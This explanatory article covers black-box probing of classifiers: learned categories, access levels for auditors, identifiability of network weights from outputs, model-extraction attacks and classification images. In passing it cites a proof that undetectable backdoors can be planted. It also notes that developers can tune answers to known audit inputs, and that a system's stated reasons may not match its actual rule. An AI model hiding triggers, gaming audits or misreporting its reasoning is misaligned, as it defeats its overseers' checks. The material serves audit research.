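# Black-box probing of classifiers: inferring learned categories from outputs alone

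## Black-box probes, learned categories and levels of access

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs by species or e-mails by whether they are spam. Most classifiers now in use learned to do this from labelled examples. A set of examples usually fits more than one category, so a trained classifier may sort by a category its makers did not intend, even though it outputs the labels they chose. Black-box probing methods try to find out what a classifier has learned. The investigator submits inputs, records the outputs and infers the category from them. The investigator does not examine the inside of the system, either because its owner forbids it or because only the system's behaviour is of interest. Other methods read the numbers inside the system, and much of the research concerns what each approach can establish without the other.

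In mathematical terms a classifier is a function f that takes an input x from some set X and returns a label from a short list. For a label y, the learned category is the set of inputs that get it:

C(y) = {x in X : f(x) = y}

This definition doesn't depend on the label's wording. Suppose the makers wanted a label to cover the set T, but the classifier applies it to the set C. Inputs in C but outside T are false alarms, and inputs in T but outside C are misses. An accuracy test on inputs similar to the training examples counts mistakes in only a small part of X, so C and T can agree perfectly there and disagree almost everywhere else.

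### The fruit sorter

Suppose a packing house trains a classifier on photographs of strawberries, cherries and tomatoes, each labelled "ripe" or "unripe". All the ripe fruit in the photographs happens to be red, and all the unripe fruit green. After training, the classifier labels every photograph correctly. It may have learned to detect ripeness, but it may equally have learned to detect red. Red is a spurious cue here, meaning a feature that went with a class in training but does not belong to the intended category. The classifier may also have learned to weigh colour against other signs, such as the sheen and fullness of the skin.

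To see how these possibilities come apart, boil each photograph down to two numbers between 0 and 1, r for redness and s for the signs of ripeness other than colour. (A real sorter works on pixels and need not contain anything like r or s.)

| Photograph | r | s | Ripeness rule: s > 0.5 | Redness rule: r > 0.5 | Mixed rule: 0.7r + 0.3s > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe strawberry | 0.9 | 0.9 | ripe | ripe | ripe |
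| Unripe strawberry | 0.1 | 0.1 | unripe | unripe | unripe |
| Ripe green apple | 0.1 | 0.9 | ripe | unripe | unripe |
| Unripe blackberry, still red | 0.9 | 0.1 | unripe | ripe | ripe |
| Ripe apricot | 0.4 | 0.9 | ripe | unripe | ripe |

All three rules fit the strawberries equally well, and ten thousand more strawberries like them would not help distinguish the rules. The apple and the blackberry separate the ripeness rule from the other two, but only the apricot, with its intermediate colour, separates pure redness from the mixture. An investigator who submits those last three photographs and reads the labels is running a behavioural probe, a set of inputs chosen so that the system's outputs reveal its learned category.

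### Extension, decision rule, internal representation

"What has the sorter learned?" can mean several things, and evidence that settles one of them may leave the others open.

It can be a question about the extension of a label, meaning the set of all inputs to which the system gives that label. This is C(y) again, treated only as a list of members. Each query settles membership for one input, and there are far too many inputs to test them all. A colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 values, each between 0 and 255, which makes about 10^72,247 possible inputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, count this among the basic limits of testing from outside, since evaluators have to rely on rules of thumb about which inputs are worth trying. Most of the possible photographs are visual noise that would never occur in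 a packing house, so someone also has to decide which part of X matters.

A decision rule describes which features of the input determine the label, and how. The right-hand columns of the table give three such rules. A rule is more useful than a list because it predicts labels for fruit that nobody has photographed yet, though any finite set of answers fits more than one rule. Different rules can also have the same extension. For example, a shape sorter that counts sides and one that counts corners pick out exactly the same triangles.

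The internal representation is the pattern of activations by which a network encodes an input on the way to its answer. A neural network passes the photograph through layers of simple units, or neurons, and each neuron's output is its activation. The weights are the numbers, set in training, that fix how strongly one neuron acts on another. Knowing f completely would still not reveal them. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, describe transformations ρ of a network's weights θ that change nothing in its behaviour:

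f(ρ(θ); x) = f(θ; x) for every input x

The simplest way to change a network's internals without changing its outputs is to swap two neurons in the same layer, together with their connections. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, all of which compute the same function. These differences are shallow, because the same activations just appear in different places. The difference is deeper if the sorter's answers depend only on redness but its middle layers also carry information about ripeness that the last layer ignores. The sorter's extension would be the same without that information.

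An activation probe looks for this kind of information. The investigator runs varied photographs through the sorter, including green apples and red blackberries, and records the activations at some layer. The investigator then trains a small second classifier to predict ripeness from those activations. If it predicts well on photographs held out of its training, the layer carries information about ripeness. Such probes are often criticised because this result doesn't show whether the sorter uses that information. The behavioural probe instead measures which label the sorter outputs when ripeness and redness disagree.

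In machine learning, "probing" usually means activation probing, which freezes a model and trains a light classifier on its intermediate representations. Li and Chu (2026), in *Edit Spillover as a Probe*, contrast this with their own method, which examines external behaviour and needs no access to the model's internals. They studied programs that edit images on instruction. When told to change the shop name "Old Wang Noodle House" on a signboard, one program also rewrote "Old Wang Special Noodles" on a distant menu. Li and Chu take unrequested edits like this as a sign that the program has learned which texts belong together. Such evidence still depends on how the investigator scores the behaviour, and their criterion is loose. It counts two regions as related when a similarity score exceeds 0.80, which is roughly the median, so about half of all altered regions will pass almost by construction.

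### Levels of access

Which probes an investigator can run depends on what the system gives back.

| Access | What the investigator gets from the fruit sorter | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | "Ripe", with no score | black-box |
| Probability | "Ripe", 0.93 | black-box |
| Free text | "Ripe, because the skin is evenly red" | black-box |
| Gradients | For every pixel, how fast the score would change if that pixel changed | white-box |
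| Activations | The output of each neuron for this photograph | white-box |
| Weights | The trained numbers themselves, to read or alter | white-box |

Here, black-box access means being able only to send inputs to a system and see its outputs. Probabilities and free text count as outputs if the system returns them as part of its answer. White-box access means being able to read or change a system's weights, activations or gradients.

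Writers on AI auditing define black-box access differently. Casper and colleagues put sampling probabilities in an intermediate "grey-box" class, along with partial views of the activations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of what auditors need, also treats access to log-probabilities as separate from black-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) places logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities, in the highest of its three access levels, with activations and gradients. A reader therefore cannot tell from the words "black-box" in a title whether the investigators had scores, and a method that needs scores will not run on a system that returns only labels.

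How much a score is worth shows in what it takes to estimate a gradient from outside. Let p(x) be the sorter's probability for "ripe". The investigator changes the i-th value in the photograph by a tiny amount ε and computes

(p(x + ε in position i) − p(x)) / ε

For the 100-by-100 photograph, that means one query for the original and 30,000 for the altered copies. With gradient access, a single backward pass yields all 30,000 numbers. The usefulness of black-box access in practice therefore depends a good deal on the query budget, the limit on how many inputs an investigator may submit. With hard labels, comparing altered copies fails almost everywhere, because a tiny change doesn't change the label unless the photograph is already on the border between "ripe" and "unripe".

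Free text comes after probabilities in the table and, unlike them, can include a reason for the classification. But that reason is also an output, and a system could print "because the skin is evenly red" after relying on the sheen. An investigator who wants to know whether redness determined the classification still has to vary the redness. Casper and colleagues warn that explanations built by black-box methods alone are often unreliable.

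They also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation, source code and the developer's own test results, but not the running system. It makes useful tests easier to design. For example, anyone who knows that all the ripe fruit in the fruit sorter's training photographs was red will think of trying a green apple, while an investigator with only the sorter has to think of that test unaided.

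*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit and shows the answers the system would give in use. It shows those answers only for the inputs that someone submits, however. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test inputs can adjust the answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place. Black-box access also cannot separate a model from the filters around it. If the packing house has added a second program that rejects bruised fruit, f describes the two programs together, and a puzzling "unripe" may have nothing to do with the trained sorter. The two papers are compatible, since the first argues for a minimum and the second is about what rigorous audits require. Outsiders have normally had only that minimum. According to *Expanding External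 Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026.

### Sealed boxes and pigeons

The phrase "black box" comes from the electronics of the 1940s. W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, described the general problem in 1956. An engineer receives a sealed box with terminals for input and output, may apply any voltage or shock to it, and has to deduce what he can about the contents. Ashby's real examples included a secret bombsight that had broken down. Somebody had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or scrap it. He thought a psychologist studying a rat in a maze faced the same problem.

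The investigator's data are a running record of inputs and outputs, which Ashby called the protocol. He argued that all anyone can learn from the box is some reworking of that record. In one of his exercises, a box has two possible inputs and four possible outputs, and the investigator tabulates which output follows each combination of input and current output. Sixteen recorded steps fill seven of the eight cells, and the last stays blank because that combination never came up. For a box about which the investigator knows nothing, Ashby considered random inputs as defensible as any others; only experience with similar boxes justifies a more targeted choice. The apple and the apricot are targeted choices, based on a prior suspicion about colour. For boxes that do not always react in the same way, Ashby advised looking for a variable missing from the record, or else settling for regularities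 in the averages. This advice also applies to language models whose answers vary from run to run.

Psychologists applied the approach to categories. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to peck at a key when a photograph contained a person. They chose "person" because, as Herrnstein explained in *Biology Can Use Trained Animals*, no finite list of visual features defines it. People appear in photographs from any angle and distance, often with half the body out of sight. Each session contained about 40 slides with people and 40 without. Pecks at a slide with a person sometimes earned food, while pecks at the others earned nothing and kept the slide on the screen for longer. Within a few weeks the birds sorted the slides about as accurately as the experimenters could, including slides the birds had never seen.

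The pigeons' mistakes reveal more about the learned category than their successes do. They missed people who were distant or partly hidden, and they sometimes pecked at distant goats or telephone poles, which a human viewer might also mistake for people. But they sometimes pecked at cars and bicycles too. A bicycle doesn't look like a person, but bicycles and people often appear together in photographs, much as redness and ripeness occur together in the packing house. Herrnstein concluded that the birds had mastered the category of person, or at least "a category sufficiently like person" for them to sort a highly mixed set of pictures correctly, though in present terms he had checked only part of the category's extension.

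In a follow-up, *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) trained eleven pigeons to sort photographs by whether they showed trees, bodies of water or one particular woman, using between 1,600 and 1,840 photographs for each category. The pictures without the target included some difficult ones, such as a stalk of celery, a vine on a cement wall and the woman's husband in her scarf. The experimenters scored the birds by estimating the chance that a picture with the target drew faster pecking than one without it, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect sorting. On new pictures, the score averaged about 0.85 for trees and 0.79 for both water and the woman.

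Herrnstein and colleagues wrote that these results did not prove that the birds' categories matched their own, because a flicker of light or a click in the circuitry might have accompanied the rewarded slides. So they assembled one set of pictures that looked hard to humans and another that looked easy. On the hard set, nine of the eleven pigeons dropped to roughly chance. On the easy set, four did better than before, five did about the same, and two failed, both of which had just seen the hard set. The results showed that the birds, with one possible exception, were responding to what they saw, but did not reveal their decision rule. The experimenters could not list what the tree pictures had in common, since the pigeons could recognise trees that were not green or leafy, and pictures of other things could have those features. They suspected that the rule was a long, complicated set of likely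 combinations of features, and doubted that finding it would be worth the effort.

Sorting tests of this kind have since become a standard tool. The review *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* lists pigeons that distinguished cubist from impressionist paintings and benign from malignant breast tissue. Other experimenters build the categories themselves so that they know which features predict each one. In *Focused and distributed*, pigeons learned to sort patterns of five coloured circles. One circle's colour always matched the category. In each pattern, three of the other four circles also matched the category, and one matched the opposite category. A bird could sort every pattern correctly by watching the one reliable circle or by following the majority of the other four. To tell these rules apart, experimenters need a new pattern in which the reliable circle indicates one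 category and the majority indicates the other.

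## What outputs can determine in theory

The pigeon experiment with coloured circles involved only two suspected rules, but an investigator of a trained classifier usually starts with far more. How far the outputs can narrow them down depends largely on what the investigator can assume before the first query.

### Counting the surviving rules

Suppose the fruit sorter receives ten yes/no features, such as red, soft and shiny, instead of a photograph. There are then 2^10 = 1,024 possible inputs. A labelling assigns "ripe" or "unripe" to every input, so there are 2^1024 possible labellings. The investigator submits ten different inputs and records the labels. Each label halves the number of labellings that still fit, which leaves 2^1014. For any untested input, half of these assign "ripe" and half assign "unripe", so the ten labels support no prediction about the other 1,014 inputs.

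Suppose the investigator knows that the sorter uses a single feature. Only 20 candidate rules remain, because each of the ten features can count either for ripeness or against it. If the true rule is "ripe if red", the first query eliminates its opposite, "ripe if not red". Each of the other 18 candidates agrees with the true rule on half of all inputs, so it matches the answers to ten random queries with probability 1/1,024. The expected number of wrong rules left is 18/1,024, or about 0.02, so ten answers almost certainly leave only the true rule. The reduction from 2^1014 labellings to one rule depends on the single-feature assumption, which the ten answers do not justify.

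Even with the assumption in place, more queries do not always help. If every red fruit in the queries is also soft, and every other fruit is firm, the outputs cannot distinguish "ripe if red" from "ripe if soft", however many queries there are. If an investigator draws all the queries from the packing house's own records, the queries will contain whatever correlations are in those records.

### Grue, hearts and kidneys

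Philosophers know this problem from the study of induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Given some future time t, an object is grue if it is observed before t and is green, or is not observed before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colours for emeralds first observed after t.

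Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed as artificial just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a definition mentions a time depends on which words the speaker starts with. Suppose "bleen" means blue if observed before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before t, and otherwise bleen", which also mentions a time. Goodman's solution was to prefer "entrenched" predicates, those with a long record of use in successful predictions. This is less help with a classifier, because training need not favour the predicates that people have found useful. A sorter could treat red fruit as ripe under the packing house's present lamps and green fruit as ripe under any others, and no photograph taken under the present lamps would reveal the difference.

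Green and grue differ on some objects, so a late enough observation can distinguish them. W. V. Quine gave a harder case in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). "Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" differ in meaning but perhaps apply to exactly the same animals. If so, watching someone sort real animals will never reveal which concept they are using. A black-box investigator can also submit an invented anatomical drawing that shows a heart and no kidneys, but this works only if the two concepts disagree on some possible input. The shape sorter that counts sides and the one that counts corners give the same output for every drawing, so outputs provide no evidence about which rule is being used.

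A further difficulty is the disjunction problem, which the philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor raised in the 1980s against theories on which a mental symbol means whatever reliably causes it. Horses cause people to think "horse", but so do cows on dark nights. On such a theory the symbol ought to mean "horse or cow on a dark night", so a person who thinks "horse" on seeing a cow in the dark is not mistaken. The learned category C(y) also leaves no room for error, because by definition it includes every input that gets the label. If the sorter labels a red, unripe blackberry "ripe", its outputs fit two descriptions equally well. It may detect ripeness and fail on blackberries, or it may detect "ripe fruit or red blackberries" and never fail. Calling the label an error requires a standard other than the outputs, such as the makers' intended set T.

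Fodor answered that cows cause "horse" thoughts only because horses do, while horses would still cause them even if cows stopped. Applying his test to the sorter means finding out whether it would stop responding to blackberries if it stopped responding to ripe fruit. Checking this would involve trying altered versions of the sorter, and an investigator who can only send inputs to the finished one has none to try.

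### What random queries guarantee

Even without ruling out every rival, an investigator can limit how often the rivals would matter. Suppose the investigator writes down a rule g and then submits n inputs, drawn independently from some source. The sorter's label matches g every time. If the two really disagreed on a share ε of inputs from that source, the chance of seeing no disagreement would be (1 − ε)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

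(1 − ε)^n = 0.05, so ε ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After n matching answers, the rate of disagreement is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 3,000 matching answers, that is about 0.1%. The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, so it is as good for photographs as for the ten-feature sorter.

This bound assumes that the investigator chose g before seeing the answers. If they instead search N candidates for one that fits, the bound must allow for each candidate's chance of fitting by luck, and it rises to ln(20N)/n. For the 20 single-feature rules, it is about 6/n. For all 2^1024 labellings, it is about 713/n, so 1,000 queries guarantee only an error rate below about 71%, which is higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

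The bound also covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the queries, so three thousand photographs taken under the present lamps guarantee nothing about photographs taken under new ones. The bound doesn't show where the remaining disagreements lie, either. If apricots make up 0.05% of the fruit, the sorter could mislabel every apricot and stay within the 0.1%. Disagreements can also be deliberate. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can build in a hidden trigger that no feasible set of queries will expose.

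### Choosing the queries

An investigator can choose inputs instead of sampling them at random. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares several kinds of question that a learner can ask about an unknown concept. In a membership query, the learner submits one input and finds out whether it belongs to the concept. In an equivalence query, the learner submits a complete rule and receives either confirmation that it is correct or a counterexample, which is an input on which the rule and the concept disagree. A black box that returns hard labels answers only membership queries.

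Well-chosen membership queries can beat random ones. For the 20 single-feature rules, the investigator first submits a fruit with all ten features, and the label shows whether the unknown feature counts for or against ripeness. A fruit with five of the ten features then halves the number of candidate features, and later queries narrow them down in the same way. Five queries always find the rule, without the residue of 0.02.

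Other concepts can take many membership queries to identify, however the queries are chosen. Suppose the sorter labels exactly one of the 1,024 combinations "ripe". Each "unripe" answer eliminates only one combination, so the investigator may need 1,023 queries. A single equivalence query would be enough, because if the investigator proposes that nothing is ripe, the only possible counterexample is the ripe combination. But only someone who already knows the sorter's whole extension can answer an equivalence query. The investigator can use random queries instead, but these give only the 3/n guarantee. With thirty features there are about a billion combinations, and 3,000 random queries would almost certainly miss the ripe one.

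Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, offer a theory of which queries are informative. Their investigator already has a collection of models with a known property, for example whether each one trained on political material, and wants to classify a new model by comparing its responses with theirs. For any query q, they write the squared distance between the responses of two models f and f′ as a sum over r directions in which models can differ:

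d²(f, f′; q) = α₁(q)·φ₁(f, f′) + … + αᵣ(q)·φᵣ(f, f′)

Here φ measures how much the two models differ in a direction, and α measures how strongly the query reveals that difference. If α is zero, the query carries no information about that direction. Let ρ be the share of possible queries with α = 0, in the direction where that share is largest. The probability that m random queries all miss a given direction is at most ρ^m. The chance that even the best classifier does no better than guessing is therefore at most r·ρ^m, plus a term that shrinks as the number of labelled models grows. With r = 1 and ρ = 0.7, the first term is 2.8% for ten queries and 0.08% for twenty. If red and soft always occur together, no query can distinguish them, so ρ is 1 and ρ^m stays at 1 however many queries are used.

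Helm and colleagues tried this on three collections of language-model systems. The first had 100 versions of a small model, and the extra training data for half of them included questions about politics and government. The second had 100 systems, half of which had an extra instruction to favour natural, time-tested approaches. The third had 120 systems, some of which could consult restricted company documents. In all three, new systems were classified at least as accurately with high-α queries (by estimated α) as with queries drawn from the whole pool, and at least as accurately with those as with queries whose estimated α was near zero. The gap was widest for the company documents. With 80 labelled systems, the error there was close to zero by the tenth high-α query but still above 10% after about twenty low-α queries.

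Exact zeros, which the theory depends on, seem to be rare, since even queries that Helm and colleagues designed to be irrelevant did better than chance. The number of labelled models can matter more than the number of queries. In their simulation with ten directions and only 100 labelled models, classification stayed close to chance no matter how many queries they allowed. An investigator with one unfamiliar classifier and nothing to compare it with cannot use the method.

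### Machines with a memory

The sorter described so far always gives the same fruit the same label. The American mathematician Edward Moore studied machines whose outputs also depend on earlier inputs, and in 1956 he proved that no finite experiment can identify a completely unknown machine of this kind. However long the experiment, some larger machine would produce the same record and then behave differently on the next step. For example, a test of 10,000 queries cannot detect a sorter that counts its queries and reverses every label from the 10,001st onwards.

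A prior assumption helps here too. Moore showed that experiments can identify a machine if the experimenter knows how many internal states it has, can get it from any state to any other, and treats states that behave identically as one. The 10,000-query sorter needs thousands of states to count queries, so assuming a low enough limit on the number of states would rule it out in advance.

Moore also described a machine in which any two states can be distinguished by some experiment, but no single experiment can determine which state the machine started in. This is because an input that separates one pair of possible starting states sends another pair into the same state, and after that no input can tell the second pair apart. *Inexhaustible uncertainty*, a later discussion of the theorem, compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, where measuring an electron's position disturbs its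 velocity. A classifier with fixed weights and no memory avoids the problem because queries don't change it, but the problem remains for a system that keeps learning from its inputs.

### When outputs determine the weights

For some families of neural network, the outputs determine much more than the extension. Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, imagined an unknown network inside a black box and asked when two networks can produce the same output for every input. They considered networks whose neurons apply tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. Their answer, which Fefferman (1994) proved in full in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, is that two such networks must have the same number of layers, the same number of neurons in each layer and the same weights, apart from two harmless changes. Someone can reorder the neurons within a hidden layer,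 or reverse the sign of every weight into and out of a hidden neuron, along with its threshold. (The threshold, or bias, is a constant that the neuron adds to its input.)

The theorem has conditions:

- No weight or threshold is zero.
- No two thresholds in a layer have the same absolute value.
- When one neuron feeds two neurons in the next layer, the ratio of the two weights is not a fraction p/q with whole numbers p and q, where q is at most 100 times the number of neurons in a layer.

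A network with randomly chosen real weights meets all of these conditions with probability 1. Some such conditions are necessary. For example, if two neurons in a layer always produce the same value, the output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights, so nobody can work out the separate weights.

Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, later settled the question for tanh networks in full generality. They stress that all such theorems assume the function is known on its entire domain. An investigator who knows it on only part of the domain can face more rival networks, never fewer. Their theorem describes how the rival networks relate to one another but doesn't give a way to construct one.

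Many modern networks replace tanh with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives sufficient conditions under which the full function determines a ReLU network's weights and biases, except for this kind of rescaling and the reordering of neurons.

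*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) deals with how many inputs are enough to determine a function on its entire domain. Its main theorem covers analytic networks, which include those built with tanh. A function is analytic if a power series describes it around every point, and its values on any small patch then determine it everywhere. For a family of analytic networks with q parameters, almost any choice of 2q + 1 inputs is enough, because any two networks in the family that give the same outputs on those inputs give the same outputs on all inputs. A network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and one output has 11,301 parameters, so almost any 22,603 inputs are enough to determine the whole function.

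If the investigator can also record the activations of every layer, the number of queries only needs to exceed the width of the widest layer. For the same network, 101 queries would be enough, given a few extra conditions on the activation function and excluding a negligible set of weights. White-box access reduces the number of queries by more than 22,000 here, but it reveals nothing about the function f that outputs could not.

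No such theorem is possible for ReLU networks. Sarangi and colleagues prove that for any finite set of queries there are two different ReLU networks, each with only three hidden neurons, that agree on all of them. The proof uses a narrow bump that fits between the queries. Suppose the investigator has tested the sorter at redness values of 0.40 and 0.44 but nowhere in between. Then the expression

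ReLU(r − 0.41) − 2·ReLU(r − 0.42) + ReLU(r − 0.43)

is zero at both points and everywhere else except between 0.41 and 0.43. Multiplied by a large enough weight, it can change the sorter's label in the middle of that interval. This is the grue problem in a network with three neurons. What survives is an approximate guarantee like the 3/n bound. With enough random queries, any network of the same shape that matches on all of them is probably close to the original on average, over inputs from the same source. The sufficient number grows roughly in proportion to L·q·ln(q), where L is the number of layers.

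Language models rely on attention, which sets how much each token, or piece of text, contributes to the result. The simplest case is a single attention "head", which is fully described by a matrix W and a vector v. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that if each token is a list of d numbers and v is not zero, d² + d queries are enough to recover W and v exactly. It also proves that queries cannot in general recover the parameters of several heads. For example, if two heads share the same W, the output depends only on the sum of their vectors.

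*Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows that if we merge the heads that share a W by adding their vectors, and discard any group whose vectors sum to zero, the outputs on three-token inputs determine everything that remains in that case. Kim and Kim's recovery algorithm uses longer inputs and takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries for H remaining heads, or 131,057 for eight heads and d = 64. It assumes exact outputs and inputs made of arbitrary numbers, whereas a real language model accepts only tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Rounded outputs cause errors in the recovered numbers, and Kim and Kim show that for some models a tiny rounding error can grow very large.

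### Recovery from hard labels

The theorems about weights mostly assume that the system returns real numbers with unlimited precision, and one such number could in principle carry unlimited information. A hard label from a two-class classifier carries at most one bit, so by the same counting as before, n labels can distinguish at most 2^n functions.

Labels also don't determine the scores behind them. A sorter that gives "ripe" a score of 2 and "unripe" a score of 1 outputs the same label as one with scores of 20 and 10, or 102 and 101. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) therefore judge a reconstructed network by how often its labels match the original's. The small networks they reconstructed had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each and classified handwritten digits or items of clothing. Every copy they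 evaluated gave the same label as the original on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs.

Those test inputs were random noise, however, so the figure doesn't show how well the copies would do on real pictures of digits or clothes. The method also assumes that the network is a fully connected ReLU network computing at high precision, and that the attacker knows the number of layers and neurons and can submit any real numbers as input. An online service that accepts only ordinary image files, with whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, would break the last assumption.

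At Eurocrypt 2025, Carlini and colleagues argued that the number of queries needed to recover a network from hard labels grows only polynomially with the network's size. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, pointed out that this argument assumes the attacker can find inputs at which each neuron switches between active and inactive. In deep trained networks, some neurons are active for almost every input. The number of queries needed to find where one of them switches can grow exponentially with depth, and if a neuron never switches, the search fails however many queries the attacker makes.

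Ito and colleagues worked around this by reconstructing the combined effect of such neurons on later layers. The copy gives the same labels as long as those neurons stay active. It is nearly as good as the original weights for identifying the learned category, because it can give a wrong label only on inputs too rare for the attack to find. However, a rule like the one about the lamps could still depend on those inputs.

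### What internal readings can add to prediction

If outputs can determine so much, how much can a look inside improve predictions of a classifier's behaviour? Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, prove an upper limit, which they use to design experiments on models with planted rules (rules that researchers trained in on purpose). An investigator has a transcript D of inputs and labels, and perhaps an explanation V that the system printed. The task is to predict the label Y of a new input X. The investigator may also have W, the result of some white-box method. Let Acc* stand for the best accuracy that any predictor could reach with the evidence in brackets, together with X. Then

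0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much W reduces uncertainty about the label, on average, for someone who already has D, V and X. It is measured in nats, and the result of a fair coin toss provides ln(2), or about 0.69 nats. The average is over possible models as well as inputs, because the investigator doesn't know which model is in the black box.

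The left-hand inequality holds because a predictor can always ignore W. For the other side, let p be the probability of "ripe" given D, V and X, and let p′ be the probability once W is available too. The best guess is whichever label is more likely, and it is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|. W therefore improves accuracy by the average of |p′ − ½| − |p − ½|, which can't be more than the average of |p′ − p|. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits this shift:

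|p′ − p| ≤ √(½ · KL)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities with W are from those without it. An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, and the average KL equals the mutual information. Together, these steps give the bound.

Suppose W adds 0.02 nats of information about the label, about 3% of the information in a fair coin toss. The bound is √0.01 = 0.1, so W can raise the best accuracy by at most ten percentage points. A gain of that size is possible. If the transcript leaves the label at 50–50 and W moves it to 60–40 in either direction, W adds 0.0201 nats and accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. But W can also add information without improving accuracy. If the transcript makes "ripe" 90% likely and W moves that to 85% or 95% with equal chance, W adds about 0.014 nats, which would allow a gain of 8.5 points. Accuracy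 stays the same, though, because the best guess is "ripe" in every case.

The position of V in the formula matters when comparing methods. If the system states its true rule when asked, V already contains the information W would supply, so W cannot improve the best prediction. Zhong and colleagues describe an "elicitation confounder", which arises when a study compares a white-box tool with investigators who never asked. The tool then gets credit for a result that elicitation, meaning getting a model to show in its outputs what it has learned, would have achieved without it.

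Once the investigator knows the function f completely, the label of every new input follows from it. W has no uncertainty left to reduce, so the bound is zero and internal readings add nothing to the prediction of outputs. In principle, this can happen early. For the analytic network with 11,301 parameters, an investigator who knows the architecture can reach this point after 22,603 exact answers. But Acc* refers to the best possible predictor, with unlimited time to compute. Sarangi and colleagues prove that those answers determine the function, but do not show how to compute the rest of it from them. An investigator with limited time may learn far more from the weights.

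Internal readings can also answer questions that are not about prediction, such as whether the shape sorter counts sides or corners.

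## Rebuilding a category from many simple judgements

Psychologists can't read a person's categories off the brain, and people describe their own categories badly. In several experimental designs, psychologists instead ask one simple question thousands of times, with different stimuli, and combine the answers to estimate the whole category. Researchers now use the same designs on neural networks. Each design requires an assumption about how a single answer relates to the category, much as the search for the fruit sorter's rule required assuming that the sorter uses one feature.

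### Classification images

A classification image shows which parts of a picture push an observer towards one answer or another. The experimenter adds random noise to pictures from two categories, shows them one at a time and records which category the observer reports. Some noise patterns happen to resemble one of the categories and tip the answer towards it. The experimenter sorts the noise patterns by answer, averages each pile and subtracts. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, give the formula as

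c = (n̄₁₂ + n̄₂₂) − (n̄₁₁ + n̄₂₁)

Here n̄₁₂ is the average noise over trials in which the picture came from category 1 and the observer answered 2, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The result c is an image.

To see why this works, suppose the fruit sorter multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the results and answers "ripe" if the total is above zero. The investigator submits pure noise, with an independent bell-curve value of standard deviation σ at each pixel. Only the part of the noise that lies along the list of weights w can affect the label. The rest is equally likely with either answer, so it averages out. That leaves

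average noise for "ripe" − average noise for "unripe" ≈ 1.6σ · w/|w|

which is the list of weights, apart from its overall size. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels with weights of equal size, this comes to about 0.057σ per pixel. The random error per pixel is about 2σ/√N after N images, which is 0.063σ for 1,000 images and 0.02σ for 10,000. So 1,000 images would leave the template lost in the noise, and 10,000 would make it fairly clear. The method needs only hard labels.

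Borji and Lin applied the method to small convolutional networks, which detect local patterns in an image. One network separated handwritten 1s from 7s, and another 5s from 6s. After about 10 million trials, the templates showed the regions that favoured one digit over the other, and a faint version appeared even when the stimuli contained no digit. They also tested a network that sorts all ten digits and labels 99.2% of test images correctly. They submitted a million images of pure noise, most of which the network labelled "8", and averaged the images that received each label. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise, and averages from only 10,000 noise images already began to look like digits.

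How much a template looks like a digit is a poor guide to how much of the decision rule it has captured. Borji and Lin classified real digits by finding the template that best matched each one. The network's templates got 25.8% right, where guessing gets 10%. The network uses combinations of features, which a linear template can't express, but this may not explain the whole shortfall, because logistic regression, which is linear, also showed a large gap. Its true weights, used as templates, got 83.8% right, while the templates recovered from noise got 47.6%. The recovered templates didn't look like digits, but they still did better than the network's.

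Some rules don't show up in the average, however many images the investigator submits. Suppose a sorter answers "ripe" whenever two particular pixels are both brighter than usual or both darker. Each of these pixels is bright in half of the "ripe" noise patterns and dark in the other half, so its average is zero. The classification image is therefore blank, even though the two pixels determine every label. Comparing how pairs of pixels vary together would reveal the rule, but a 28-by-28 image has 306,936 pairs, and this test could still miss a rule about three pixels.

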